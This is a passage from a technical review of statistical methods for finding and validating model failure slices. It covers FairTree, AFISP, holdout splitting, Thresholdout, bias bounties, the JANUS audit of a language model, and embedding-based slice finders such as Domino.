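FairTree, Debelak's audit method, adapts a technique from educational testing for checking whether an exam question is harder for one group of students than for another group of equal ability. Like Chouldechova and G'Sell's method for comparing two models, it recursively partitions the examples. But it tests a single model's performance and uses a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes.

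One of the two versions uses permutation. It takes each possible cut-off in turn, shuffles the examples between the two sides 5,000 times, and compares the real difference in average loss with the shuffled differences. This is a valid test of one cut-off, but an attribute like age has dozens, and choosing the best of them makes a chance difference more likely to look significant. Repeating the search for the best cut-off after each shuffle would correct for this.

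The fluctuation version tests all the cut-offs at once. It sorts the n examples by age, say, and takes each one's residual r, the prediction minus the true value. It then keeps a running total of how far the residuals are from their average:

W(k) = (1 / (σ√n)) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄), summed over the k youngest

Here r̄ is the average residual and σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The total starts and ends at zero. If the residuals have nothing to do with age, the total wanders around zero like a random walk that has to return to its starting point (a Brownian bridge). If the predictions are too high for people over 80, the total falls steadily until age 80 and then rises back to zero. By chance, its greatest distance from zero exceeds 1.358 only 5% of the time. Every cut-off is a point on this path, so the limit covers them all without any shuffling.

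How much searching for a cut-off raises the difference needed for significance depends on where the cut-off is. At a cut-off with a share q of the examples below it, the path's distance from zero is √n × q(1 − q) × (difference between the two average residuals) / σ. With 10,000 examples and a σ of 0.3, the difference between the younger and older halves has to be about 0.016 to be significant, compared with 0.012 if the developer had chosen that cut-off in advance. For the oldest 1%, it has to be 0.41, compared with 0.06 for a cut-off chosen in advance. The fluctuation test is therefore poor at finding small slices at the ends of a range.

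Debelak compared both versions with SliceLine, an older search tool by Sagadeeva and Boehm that ranks slices by a score. The simulated data had five yes/no attributes. In some simulations none of them mattered, and in others one shifted the predictions by 0.2 points on a four-point scale. With its default setting, SliceLine never reported any slices. The table includes its results with the more sensitive setting that Debelak chose.

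| Examples | False positives: permutation | False positives: fluctuation | False positives: SliceLine | Power: permutation | Power: fluctuation | Power: SliceLine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 6% | 11% | 95% |
| 200 | 5% | 3% | 76% | 6% | 43% | 78% |
| 500 | 4% | 3% | 26% | 9% | 94% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 5% | 3% | 17% | 100% | 14% |

SliceLine's results look very poor, but the setting Debelak varied controls the size of the effect it searches for, not its false positive rate. Debelak concludes that SliceLine is impractical to tune without knowing the size of the real effect. A developer could tune it without that knowledge by running it many times on shuffled losses and choosing a score cut-off that the top slice exceeds in only 5% of runs.

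The two versions of FairTree aren't directly comparable either, because the fluctuation test uses signed residuals and the permutation test uses the average squared error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, shifting the predictions by 0.2 moves the average residual by 0.4 standard deviations. The same shift raises the average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.29, about 0.11 standard deviations, so a test of squared error needs about 12 times as many examples to detect it. Much of the fluctuation test's advantage probably comes from this difference in sensitivity.

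These false positive rates also don't show that the permutation version can handle many cut-offs, because a yes/no attribute has only one. Debelak included a randomly scrambled age variable in a test on census data, and neither version flagged it, but that is only one case. The Bonferroni correction also starts over in each branch, so after a real first split, two branches each have a 5% chance of a false split, and the chance of at least one is nearly 10%.

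The fluctuation version separates bias from scatter by following its test for bias with a second test, on the squared residuals. It first subtracts each group's average so that bias doesn't look like scatter. In simulations with 500 examples, it correctly identified 89% of cases with only bias, 83% with only extra scatter and 80% with both. The permutation version uses a rule of thumb based on which difference is larger, and correctly identified 47%, 93% and 27% of these cases, respectively.

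On the census data, Debelak added a constant error for people under 25 and random noise for people working over 55 hours a week. Both versions of FairTree detected both problems, but the fluctuation version labelled each as a mixture of bias and scatter, probably because even trivial differences are statistically significant with about 9,000 examples. The fluctuation version took about 0.02 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the permutation version. When Debelak grouped ages into decades, as many slice finders require, FairTree put the boundary at 35 instead of 25.

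### AFISP's 13 subgroups

Subbaswamy and colleagues built a search called AFISP that is much harder to correct. They applied it to the same deterioration model and 60,998 hospital stays as Slice Finder, which flagged 748 slices. AFISP reported only 13. It works in three stages:

1. It estimates each patient's expected loss from 91 features and collects the patients with the worst values. The model's AUC was 0.986 for everyone and fell below a threshold of 0.944 among the worst 10%. (The threshold was the AUC of a simpler model.)
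2. It trains a classifier to distinguish this worst tenth from everyone else using simple rules, such as "sepsis and anaemia". It keeps the rules that appear in at least 2.2% of a large collection of decision trees.
3. It tests whether the AUC in each resulting subgroup is below 0.944, applies Holm's correction, and drops subgroups with an effect size under 0.4.

Subbaswamy and colleagues learned the rules from the 60,998 stays and describe no separate data for testing them, so the tests used the same patients from whom the rules were learned. Holm's correction covered only the rules that the second stage produced, not the many others it might have produced if the errors had been distributed differently.

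Subbaswamy and colleagues report that all 13 p-values are below 0.0001 after correction, but at least one of them can't be right. Subgroup 11, the 422 patients with nonspecific lung disease and no infection, has an AUC of 0.92 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 0.95, which contains the threshold of 0.944.

The likely cause is how they used the bootstrap. They resampled each subgroup's patients 100 times, calculated an AUC each time, and tested whether the 100 AUCs were below the threshold. The standard deviation of those AUCs is already the standard error, which is about 0.013 for subgroup 11. The measured AUC is 1.9 standard errors below the threshold, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction. But a test that treats the 100 AUCs as independent measurements divides the standard error by √100, or ten, so the AUC appears to be 19 standard errors below the threshold.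 With 10,000 resamples it would appear to be about 190 standard errors below, although resampling adds no patients.

Repeating the calculation with the published intervals shows roughly which subgroups would survive. The first seven, which mostly involve respiratory failure, lung disease or sepsis, are more than five standard errors below the threshold and would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 34,716 slices with at most two features. Subgroups 8 and 9 would narrowly fail it. The last four are only about two or three standard errors below the threshold, which is unremarkable for the best results of a large search. AFISP also considered rules with three features, so a full correction would be somewhat stricter.

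Subbaswamy and colleagues also report that Slice Finder's 748 slices included all 13 of AFISP's subgroups. This overlap can't rule out chance, because both tools searched the same patients and would have found the same chance patterns. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their settings, since they had Slice Finder ignore slices of fewer than 400 patients and two of the 13 subgroups have only about 310. In a separate simulation with a planted failure, AFISP found it 83% of the time and Slice Finder 95%. They don't report a simulation without a failure, which would have shown how often AFISP raises a false alarm.

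A developer could run a permutation test by keeping each patient's risk score and outcome together, randomly reassigning these pairs to the patients' sets of features, and repeating all three stages. In the shuffled data, nearly every subgroup of a few hundred patients would have an AUC close to 0.986, so AFISP would probably report very little. Chance would then clearly not explain its 13 original subgroups as a set, but the borderline ones would remain doubtful, because the test wouldn't show whether their AUCs are really below 0.944. Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend AFISP for generating hypotheses and note that they couldn't check the subgroups elsewhere because their data came from only one hospital network.

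## Checking reported slices on held-out data

Subbaswamy and colleagues could have set aside half of their hospital stays, run AFISP on the rest, and tested the slices it found on the half they had set aside. The fourth premise of the argument for borrowing trial methods is that a second sample can test a slice found in the first. This is true if the slicing rule is fixed, so that it gives a definite yes or no for any new example, as "sepsis and anaemia" does. The holdout set must also be previously unused and the examples independent of one another, and developers can easily break both conditions without noticing.

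### Why a split works

A search picks slices partly because errors happened to fall inside them on the discovery set. The holdout examples had no influence on that choice, so they can be treated as if they were collected after the slicing rule was written down. A slice with no real gap therefore has a 5% chance of a significant result in a 5% test, however the developer found it. This is true even if nobody knows how many slices the search considered or can rerun it, so the slice could come from a person's hunch after reading wrong answers.

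A developer who tests ten slices on the holdout set still has to correct for ten tests, because ten independent slices without real gaps, each tested at the 5% level, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The developer doesn't have to correct for the other 790 slices in the original search, because the search ruled them out on different examples. The developer can also calculate Cherian and Candès's simultaneous bounds and flags for just these ten slices.

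Some trials work this way too. In an adaptive signature design, which Xi and colleagues describe, investigators use one set of patients to build a model that predicts who will benefit from the drug and to choose a cut-off score. They then test the drug in the held-out patients who score above the cut-off. The protocol specifies in advance how investigators will find the subgroup, but doesn't define the subgroup.

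Splitting the data reduces power, as Gui and colleagues point out. If the developer in the running example splits the 10,000 examples in half, the standard error for a slice that contains a quarter of them rises from 0.69 points to 0.98. Suppose all 800 slices are this size and one has a real gap of 3.5 points. If the developer picks the ten worst-looking slices in one half and tests them on the other with Bonferroni's correction, they will select and confirm the slice with the real gap about three times in four. If they instead tested all 800 slices on the undivided data with Bonferroni's correction, they would detect it nearly nine times in ten.

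Splitting the data is therefore most useful when nobody can list the candidate slices in advance, and a poor choice otherwise. Even when it is useful, it reduces statistical power. For example, AFISP's subgroup 11 would have had only about 211 patients in a holdout set, and its AUC would have been about 1.3 standard errors below the threshold instead of 1.9.

### Gaps that shrink

The largest gap found in a search usually overstates the real one and tends to shrink on new data, an effect called selection inflation. Among 800 independent slices with no real gaps, the worst-looking one will have a measured gap of about 3.1 points in a discovery set of 5,000 and an average gap of zero in the holdout set.

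The measured gap of a real failure also shrinks on held-out data if the real gap is small. A slice with a real gap of two points needs a measured gap of about 2.2 points to reach the top ten, so it gets there mostly when chance inflates the measurement. In the searches that report it, its measured gap averages 2.9 points. A slice with a real gap of five points would reach the top ten almost regardless of chance, so its measured gap would hardly shrink.

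Holdout results can be inflated in the same way. A slice needs a holdout gap of about 2.5 points to be significant after a correction for ten tests. When the slice with a true gap of two points passes, its holdout gap averages 3.1. A developer who publishes only the slices that pass will exaggerate their gaps, but can avoid this by publishing the holdout gaps of all ten.

Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, built sample splitting into a search for groups that respond differently to a treatment. They call a decision tree "honest" if it uses one sample to choose the groups and another to estimate the effect in each group. The first sample also determines how many splits to keep. Ordinary confidence intervals are then valid for each group, even with few patients and many traits.

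Honesty also changes how the tree should grow. An ordinary tree splits wherever doing so improves the fit to the data used to grow it. Athey and Imbens's splitting rule accounts for the noisier estimates that small leaves will give in the second sample, so it creates a small leaf only if the difference seems large enough to justify the noise. They first develop the method for average outcomes and then extend it to treatment effects, so a developer can grow an honest tree on a single model's losses, with no comparison arm.

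Honesty only partly removes the problem of multiple tests, though Athey and Imbens present it as a way to search without worrying about them. If a tree has 20 leaves, each with a 95% confidence interval, on average one interval will miss the true value, so someone who reports only the worst leaf still needs a correction.

Honesty can also make predictions less accurate. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compared honest and ordinary forests, which average the predictions of many trees, on 7,500 benchmark datasets. Honest forests needed up to 27% more data to predict individual treatment effects equally well, because an honest tree has fewer examples for finding the right splits. In a simple case where only one trait matters, an ordinary tree exaggerates the effect when it splits on that trait, but it picks that trait more often, so its estimates are closer to the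 truth on average.

Whether this matters depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to send the riskiest inputs to a human reviewer needs good predictions for individual inputs, and may get better ones from a tree that isn't honest. But publishing the claim that a model is wrong 12 percentage points more often on some slice requires an unbiased estimate for that slice, which an honest tree provides. Honesty also hurt predictions most where effects varied a lot and were easy to detect, and a search using half the data is least likely to miss failures like those.

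### JANUS

Repantis and colleagues combine a comparison with chance and a holdout check in a procedure called JANUS. It starts from a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is longer than the median", each of which defines a slice. The auditor has to settle the list without looking at errors in either the discovery set or the holdout set. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Calculate each slice's gap on the discovery set. Large gaps in either direction count.
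2. Create decoys. For each one, pick a property at random and shuffle its yes/no values across the examples, so that the slice keeps its size but any gap is due to chance.
3. For each possible cut-off, count how many slices and how many decoys have gaps at least that large, and estimate the share of false discoveries.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off for which this estimate is at most 10%.
5. Check the slices that reach the cut-off on the holdout set. Confirm a slice if its gap has the same sign as before and is at least 10 points, with enough examples inside and outside the slice.

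The estimate in step 3 is

estimated false discovery proportion = (L / K) × D / max(1, R)

Of L slices and K decoys, R slices and D decoys reach the cut-off. D/K estimates how often chance produces a gap that large, so L × D/K estimates how many slices would get through by luck. Dividing that number by R gives the estimated share of passing slices that got through by luck. With 10 slices and 200 decoys, if six slices and 12 decoys reach the cut-off, the estimated share is (10 × 12/200) / 6, or 10%, which is just low enough.

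Repantis and colleagues audited Claude Haiku 4.5 three times with JANUS. One audit used the 160 questions about linked tables. The others used samples from two public benchmarks: MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long texts. The table also includes their simulation results on how often JANUS and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure confirm a false slice when there are no real gaps, and how large a gap has to be for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time.

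| Audit | Questions | Wrong answers | Slices tested | Slices confirmed | Any false report: JANUS | Any false report: Benjamini–Hochberg | Gap needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 58 | 10 | 6 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 66 | 7 | 0 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 46–47 points |

Five of the six confirmed slices involve questions that need a long chain of lookups, a difficulty that Repantis and colleagues had built in. They count these five as one pattern. In the sixth slice, the model did better than elsewhere. It was wrong 22.5% of the time when the facts it needed were near the ends of the tables, and 50% otherwise. The six gaps in error rate averaged 41 percentage points in the discovery set and 38 in the holdout set, and three of them were larger in the holdout set. Selection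 inflation had little effect because there were only ten candidates and the gaps were so large.

The decoys had no advantage over standard methods. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six slices and none on the two benchmarks. An uncorrected test at the 5% level selected only four. This can happen because Benjamini–Hochberg compares the sixth-smallest of ten p-values with 6 × 0.10/10, or 0.06, which is a looser threshold than 0.05.

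Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the errors 50,000 times within the discovery set and within the holdout set, which removes every real gap. On LongBench v2, JANUS confirmed a false slice in 8.5% of runs, largely because it used too few decoys. With 41 slices and 100 decoys, a single decoy above the cut-off would raise the estimate for a lone slice to 41%, so that slice has to score higher than all 100 decoys. The best of 41 independent slices with no real gap would do this 29% of the time (41/141). In the simulation, at least one slice passed the discovery stage in 23% of runs, and the holdout check reduced this to 8.5%. With 1,000 decoys, JANUS confirmed a false slice in 3.7% of runs.

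### Ten points on the holdout set

Repantis and colleagues say that their holdout check is not a significance test. The gap needed to pass a significance test shrinks as the amount of data grows, whereas JANUS always requires 10 points. The LongBench v2 holdout set has 60 questions, and the model gets about half wrong. If a slice contains 30 of the 60 questions, the standard error of its gap is about 13 points. A slice of that size with no real gap would therefore pass about a quarter of the time, and smaller ones would pass more often. With 10,000 questions, the standard error for a slice containing half of them would be one point, and a slice with no real gap would almost never pass.

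Requiring a measured gap of at least 10 points also doesn't show that the real gap is that large. A slice with a real gap of exactly 10 points passes about half the time, however large the holdout set. For the slice of 30, an auditor would need a measured gap of about 21 points to show with 95% confidence that the real gap was above zero, and about 31 points to show that it was above 10.

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2 with a different split, 20 of 34 slices had gaps of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one of the 20 passed an uncorrected significance test (p = 0.008). That slice consisted of examples that mention many named entities. The model's error rate on it was 36 points lower than elsewhere in the discovery set but only 5 points lower in the holdout set, so the slice failed the check.

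A correction for 34 tests would also have rejected this slice, since it raises the p-value to 0.28. Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that the shrinkage doesn't prove there was no real difference. With 58 examples in the holdout set, a measured gap of −5 points is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about −31 to +21. Without the discovery test, the holdout check would have confirmed three of the 20 slices. That is no evidence that any of them are real, because about five would pass by chance if none had a real gap.

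The results on the public benchmarks provide very little evidence about whether the model has failure slices there. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point gap only 9.7% of the time for MuSiQue and 3.8% for LongBench v2. SliceLine found groups with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 44% and 51% overall. Some of those groups could be real failures that JANUS had too little data to confirm. The two methods also tested different sets of slices.

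A formula from the same paper gives a rough estimate of how much holdout data an auditor needs. Suppose the model is wrong 40% of the time outside a slice and 55% inside it. For the slice to have an 80% chance of passing the holdout check, the auditor needs about 280 holdout examples if half of them are in the slice, and nearly 800 if a tenth are. The auditor also needs enough discovery data to find the slice.

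### Using a holdout set more than once

Suppose a developer tests the slice "over 80" on the holdout set, and the slice narrowly fails. The developer goes back to the discovery set, tries "over 78" and "over 80 and admitted by ambulance", and checks these on the same holdout set. The choice of new slices depends partly on luck in the holdout data. A correction for three tests isn't enough, because the developer would have tried different slices if the holdout results had been different.

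Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how badly reusing a holdout set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated a discovery set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 random attributes and labels chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then simulated an analyst who kept the attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and tested it on the same holdout set. Its measured accuracy was over 63%, because each attribute was slightly correlated with the holdout labels by chance and combining 500 of them added up these small correlations.

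The safest solution is a new holdout set for each round, but labelled data is expensive. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which lets analysts reuse a holdout set by limiting what they learn from it. Analysts can do anything they like with the discovery set, but can only query the holdout set through the algorithm. For each query, such as a classifier's accuracy, it works like this:

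1. Calculate the average in both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus a little random noise, return the discovery average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering once the budget runs out.

An answer from step 2 reveals almost nothing about the holdout set, so analysts can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose a false pattern. In the coin-flip experiment, using Thresholdout kept the analyst from getting a misleading result. When Dwork and colleagues linked 20 attributes to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

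The guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. Under the paper's main theorem, it takes about 1.4 million holdout examples to answer 100 queries to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use.

Small slices are a further problem because Thresholdout uses averages over the whole holdout set. To check a slice, a developer could ask for the share of all examples that are in the slice and that the model gets wrong. If the slice contains 3% of the examples, this share is between 0 and 0.03 in both the discovery and holdout sets, so the difference can't reach the 0.04 threshold. Apart from the effect of the noise, Thresholdout would then return the discovery result, however inflated it was. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes another method for reusing holdout data and reports that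 it covers a wider range of hypotheses.

### Bias bounties

Reusing held-out data is hardest to avoid when outsiders search for the slices. Software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who find security flaws, and Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose something similar for failure slices. Participants submit a slicing rule and a new model that does better on the slice. An automatic checker tests each pair on a holdout set. If it accepts the pair, the company's system uses the new model for examples in the slice and the old one for everything else.

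Participants have to submit a rule because they could otherwise hand in a cherry-picked collection of errors. They have to submit a better model because some slices, such as blurry images, may be hard for any model. (The scheme can't reveal problems that better training data or extra inputs would solve, as Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge.)

The checker multiplies the slice's share of the examples by the improvement in average loss within the slice. With a target of ε, it accepts the submission if this product is at least 3ε/4. If ε is 0.05, a slice with a quarter of the examples needs an improvement of at least 0.15. With enough data, there is a high probability that the true value of the product is at least ε/2 for every accepted submission and below ε for every rejected one.

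This guarantee holds even if participants adapt to earlier results, because they see only whether the checker accepted each submission, and the checker stops after 2/ε acceptances. With 1,000 submissions and at most 40 acceptances, there are at most 1,000⁴⁰ possible sequences of results. Globus-Harris and colleagues correct for the submissions that participants would make under every sequence, which is in effect a Bonferroni correction for every slice that anyone might have submitted. The number of possible sequences is huge, but the amount of data needed grows only with its logarithm.

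Even so, it is a lot of data:

holdout examples needed = 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

U is the maximum number of submissions and δ is the accepted risk of any mistake. For 1,000 submissions, a 5% risk and an ε of 0.05, the formula gives about 5.5 million examples. If participants had to choose all their submissions in advance, a similar calculation would give about 136,000. Both are worst-case figures, so a real bounty could probably use fewer examples, but without the guarantee.

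Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 students, who worked in 36 teams on census data. To save time, they left out the protection against reuse and showed students the holdout errors after every attempt. One of the most successful teams had 15 submissions accepted. The team defined its last slice with a classifier trained to predict the current model's errors. The slice contained only 0.09% of the data, and its error rate fell from 56% to 32%. A holdout set of 30,000 people would include only 27 from this slice, so the improvement could easily be luck.

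A larger trial in 2023 kept an extra set of data for the final evaluation. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *Diversified Ensembling*, had 45 teams of students improve a shared model that predicted income. The teams made 6,914 submissions, nearly half of them from one team that had automated its search, and 20 were accepted. The organisers used 15% of the 485,906 records to decide which submissions to accept and another 15% to evaluate the final model. The shared model's squared error on that last set was 17,010, just below the best single team's 17,012. Any overfitting to the data used for acceptance couldn't make these final figures look better than they should. Developers who want to refine their slices over several rounds can also keep a final set, as long as they use it only once.

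### Patients, templates and near-duplicates

A holdout set can also fail on its first use if its examples aren't independent of those in the discovery set. Suppose a hospital has ten X-rays from each patient, and a model gets either all of a patient's X-rays wrong or none of them. It fails on 10% of patients, who have nothing else in common. A developer tests 800 slices with five patients each. By chance, the model will fail on at least three of the five patients in about seven of these slices, an error rate of 60% or more.

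If the developer splits the X-rays at random, nearly every patient will have some in both sets. All seven slices will then show roughly the same high error rate in both sets, and will seem confirmed even though the developer has only measured the same patients twice. The developer should put all of a patient's X-rays in the same set. The holdout patients in each slice will then be new, and the model will fail on about 10% of them.

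Splitting by patient doesn't solve everything, because repeated X-rays also make the usual standard error too small. With m records per patient and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same patient's records, the variance is larger by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose a holdout slice has 100 X-rays from ten patients, with a within-patient correlation of 0.5. The variance is 5.5 times larger than it would be if the X-rays were independent, which raises the standard error from about 3 points to 7. A test that ignores this will have a false positive rate of roughly 24% instead of 5%. The developer can avoid the problem by calculating one error rate per patient and treating patients as the examples. If a test shuffles an attribute that belongs to the patient, the developer should shuffle it between patients, not between X-rays. JANUS shuffles individual examples, and Repantis and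 colleagues caution that their simulations don't show how it performs on clustered data.

Language model tests often have clusters too, because people write questions from templates. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions from eight templates, and the only template that contains the word "unless" is also badly worded. A search will report "questions containing 'unless'" as a failure slice. After a random split, the slice will also appear in the held-out set, because both sets contain questions from the bad template. But the model may have no trouble with "unless" in other questions. If the developer kept each template's questions in one set, they would see that this benchmark can't test the claim, because no other template uses the word.

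Near-duplicates have the same effect but are harder to spot, because no patient number or template name links them. The same photograph may appear in several sizes, or the same question with a few words changed. Developers need to look for such copies before splitting the data and keep each group of copies in the same split.

The right way to split the data depends on how widely the claim should apply. A random split of X-rays can test a claim about more X-rays from the same patients. Testing a claim about new patients requires splitting by patient, and testing a claim about other hospitals requires holding out whole hospitals.

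## Slices found by clustering or written by a language model

A developer can build slices of hospital records from columns such as age, sex and route of admission, but a photograph has no such columns. Tools that search images or text therefore begin with an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a neural network computes for each input, so that similar inputs get similar numbers. The tools look for clusters of similar inputs on which the model being tested does badly, and a person or a language model then tries to identify what the inputs in each cluster have in common. Nobody can list these slices in advance, because the search itself produces them.

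### Three claims about one cluster

Suppose a tool searches 10,000 chest X-rays and finds a cluster of 200 on which a model is wrong 50% of the time, compared with 10% elsewhere. Someone looks through the cluster and sees a pacemaker in 160 of the X-rays. If they report that "the model fails on pacemakers", that could mean any of three things.

| Claim | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Cluster claim: the model does worse on X-rays in this cluster | X-rays that the tool assigns to the cluster have the same error rate as the rest |
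| Description claim: the model does worse on X-rays that show a pacemaker | X-rays with a pacemaker have the same error rate as those without |
| Causal claim: pacemakers cause the errors | Adding or removing a pacemaker, with everything else unchanged, would leave the error rate the same |

The cluster's gap is 40 points, but the gap for pacemakers may be far smaller. Suppose 1,600 of the 10,000 X-rays show a pacemaker, and the model is wrong on half of the 160 inside the cluster and on 10% of the 1,440 outside it. The model is then wrong on 224 of the 1,600, or 14%, compared with about 10% of X-rays without a pacemaker. Assigning new X-rays to the cluster would not reveal this, because the cluster's gap would still be 40 points.

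Even a large performance gap between patients with and without pacemakers wouldn't show that pacemakers cause the model's errors. Patients with pacemakers tend to be older and have more heart disease, and the model may do just as badly on similar patients without one.

### How Domino finds a slice

Domino, the 2022 tool that Eyuboglu and colleagues built, set the pattern for much of what followed. It works in three steps:

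1. Embed the inputs with a network such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to place images and text in the same space. A photo of a dog ends up near the words "a dog".
2. Fit a mixture model, which assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of model predictions.
3. Describe each slice. Domino averages the slice's embeddings, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the closest match from a list of thousands of phrases.

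The mixture model looks for the slices that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(embeddingᵢ | slice j) × P(labelᵢ | slice j)^γ × P(predictionᵢ | slice j)^γ

where i runs over the examples and j over the slices. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. By default it is 10, which is a lot. Imagine one slice in which 90% of patients have a collapsed lung and the model calls 90% of X-rays normal, and another in which both figures are 50%. If the model misses a collapsed lung, the label and prediction together favour the 90% slice by a factor of about 127,000. If it correctly calls a healthy lung normal, they favour the 50% slice by a factor of about 27,000. Two X-rays that look identical can easily land in different slices because the model got one right and the other wrong.

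Domino uses each X-ray's label and prediction to form slices, which helps it find failures but also builds a performance gap into the slice. Even if the model's errors were completely random, Domino could form a slice that consists mostly of missed collapsed lungs. The gap would be just as large on a holdout set, because the slicing rule uses the labels and predictions there too and collects missed collapsed lungs again.

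Eyuboglu and colleagues included a baseline that sorts examples only by label and prediction. One of its slices is "sick patients whom the model called healthy", which has a 100% error rate in any dataset because every example in it is an error. Where a model had learned to rely on a misleading clue, this baseline found the planted slices better than Domino did. This is probably because such a model's false alarms are already close to the right slice. For example, a bird detector that has learned to look for sky will raise most of its false alarms on pictures of empty sky.

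Across 1,235 tests with a known failure, Domino found 36% of the failures, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In everyday photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the correct name or a synonym 35–41% of the time, depending on the kind of failure. Every test contained a failure, though, so these results don't measure how often Domino describes one that isn't there. Its last step picks the closest available phrase, so it returns a phrase for any cluster.

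### Newer searches

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, replace the mixture model with a direct search for examples that have high losses and lie close together. The search gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ × wⱼ × qᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to no more than a fixed share of the dataset, and the examples with the highest weights form the slice. Because the search needs only a loss, it also works for tasks such as object detection. On the benchmark from the Domino paper, 47–61% of the ten most typical examples in a slice came from the planted failure, compared with 36–53% for Domino.

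The search uses the model's losses to choose the slice, so a performance gap on the same data doesn't prove that the slice is a real weakness. For example, if the model is wrong on a random 10% of the examples, the slice may contain 5% of all examples, and λ is zero, the search will return a slice with an error rate of 100%. A larger λ makes the slice more compact and reduces this inflation. The search also returns a list of examples rather than a rule, so anyone who wants to check the slice on a holdout set has to add a rule, such as "most of its nearest neighbours are in the slice".

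*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to the causal claim by studying concept bottleneck models. These models first predict named features of an image, such as "medium-sized" or "lake in the background", and then compute an answer from those predictions alone. Developers can overwrite one predicted feature and see how the answer changes. CB-SLICE uses such changes to find the features that most influence the model's wrong answers. It then clusters the wrong answers by those features and describes each cluster by the features that most affect which images are placed in it.

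One of their examples uses Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which most land birds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. The model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds over water, so the background alone can't explain its failures, though the familiar account is that models fail on these images. For one cluster of land birds that it mistook for waterbirds, the model also wrongly predicted the feature "medium-sized", and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds.

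CB-SLICE clusters only wrong answers, so every slice has an error rate of 100% and there is no difference in error rate to test. A developer could measure one by assigning the correctly classified images to the same clusters. The evidence about causes is also limited, because the score for each feature measures how far the answer moves when the feature changes, whether or not it moves towards the truth. The score also weights each change by the probability that the model gave to the new value, so a feature that the model gets confidently wrong tends to score low. Setting the feature to its true value and counting how many wrong answers become right would be a more direct test, but it would not show what in the picture made the model misjudge the bird's size.

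### Descriptions that come first

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order and starts with the description. It tests object detectors, which draw boxes around things such as bicycles and trucks. A language model writes possible failures, such as "bicycle at night", from a short account of the task, then adds more based on captions for a sample of the images. A model that handles both images and text then answers whether each description fits each object, and its relative confidence in "yes" becomes a matching score from 0 to 1. The method keeps a description if the detector's errors become more common as the score rises.

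This order lets a developer apply a Bonferroni correction. The language model wrote the descriptions from the account of the task, so they don't depend on the detector's errors, and the developer can count all of them, including those the method drops.

Zhang and colleagues mainly use a fixed cut-off instead. They take the objects with scores above 0.5, sort them by score, and fit a line relating errors to scores in a sliding window. They keep the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. Suppose 250 objects match a description, with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the detector is wrong on 30% of them whatever their score. In a window of 50 objects, the slope has a standard error of about 2.2, so it exceeds 0.2 by chance nearly half the time. With five separate windows, the method would keep this worthless description about 96% of the time.

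Zhang and colleagues' benchmark couldn't reveal this problem because, when they built it, they replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer wherever an error didn't belong to a known failure. This removed the scattered errors that would have produced false slopes. On this benchmark, the method recovered 90% of the known failures. It produced 102 slices, and a language model judged that 74% of them corresponded to a known failure. They also tried a version that uses rank correlations and p-values, to which they could apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and it did about as well.

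The method also can't measure how often a kind of object causes false alarms, because it examines only the objects that the detector found, the objects it missed and the places where it reported an object that wasn't there. A dumpster is included if the detector mistakes it for a truck but left out if the detector correctly ignores it. The error rate among the dumpsters examined is then 100%, even if the detector correctly ignores 99 out of every 100. To test the description claim, a developer would have to collect dumpsters regardless of how the detector handled them.

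### What people see in a slice

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how accurately people describe clusters. They used photos in which an object-detection model might miss an airplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. Of the 60 slices, 20 came from Domino, 20 came from PlaneSpot, a similar tool that clusters the model's internal activations, and 20 were random collections of the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices, with up to 20 photos per slice. For each slice, they described one kind of photo on which they thought the model did badly. Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 descriptions.

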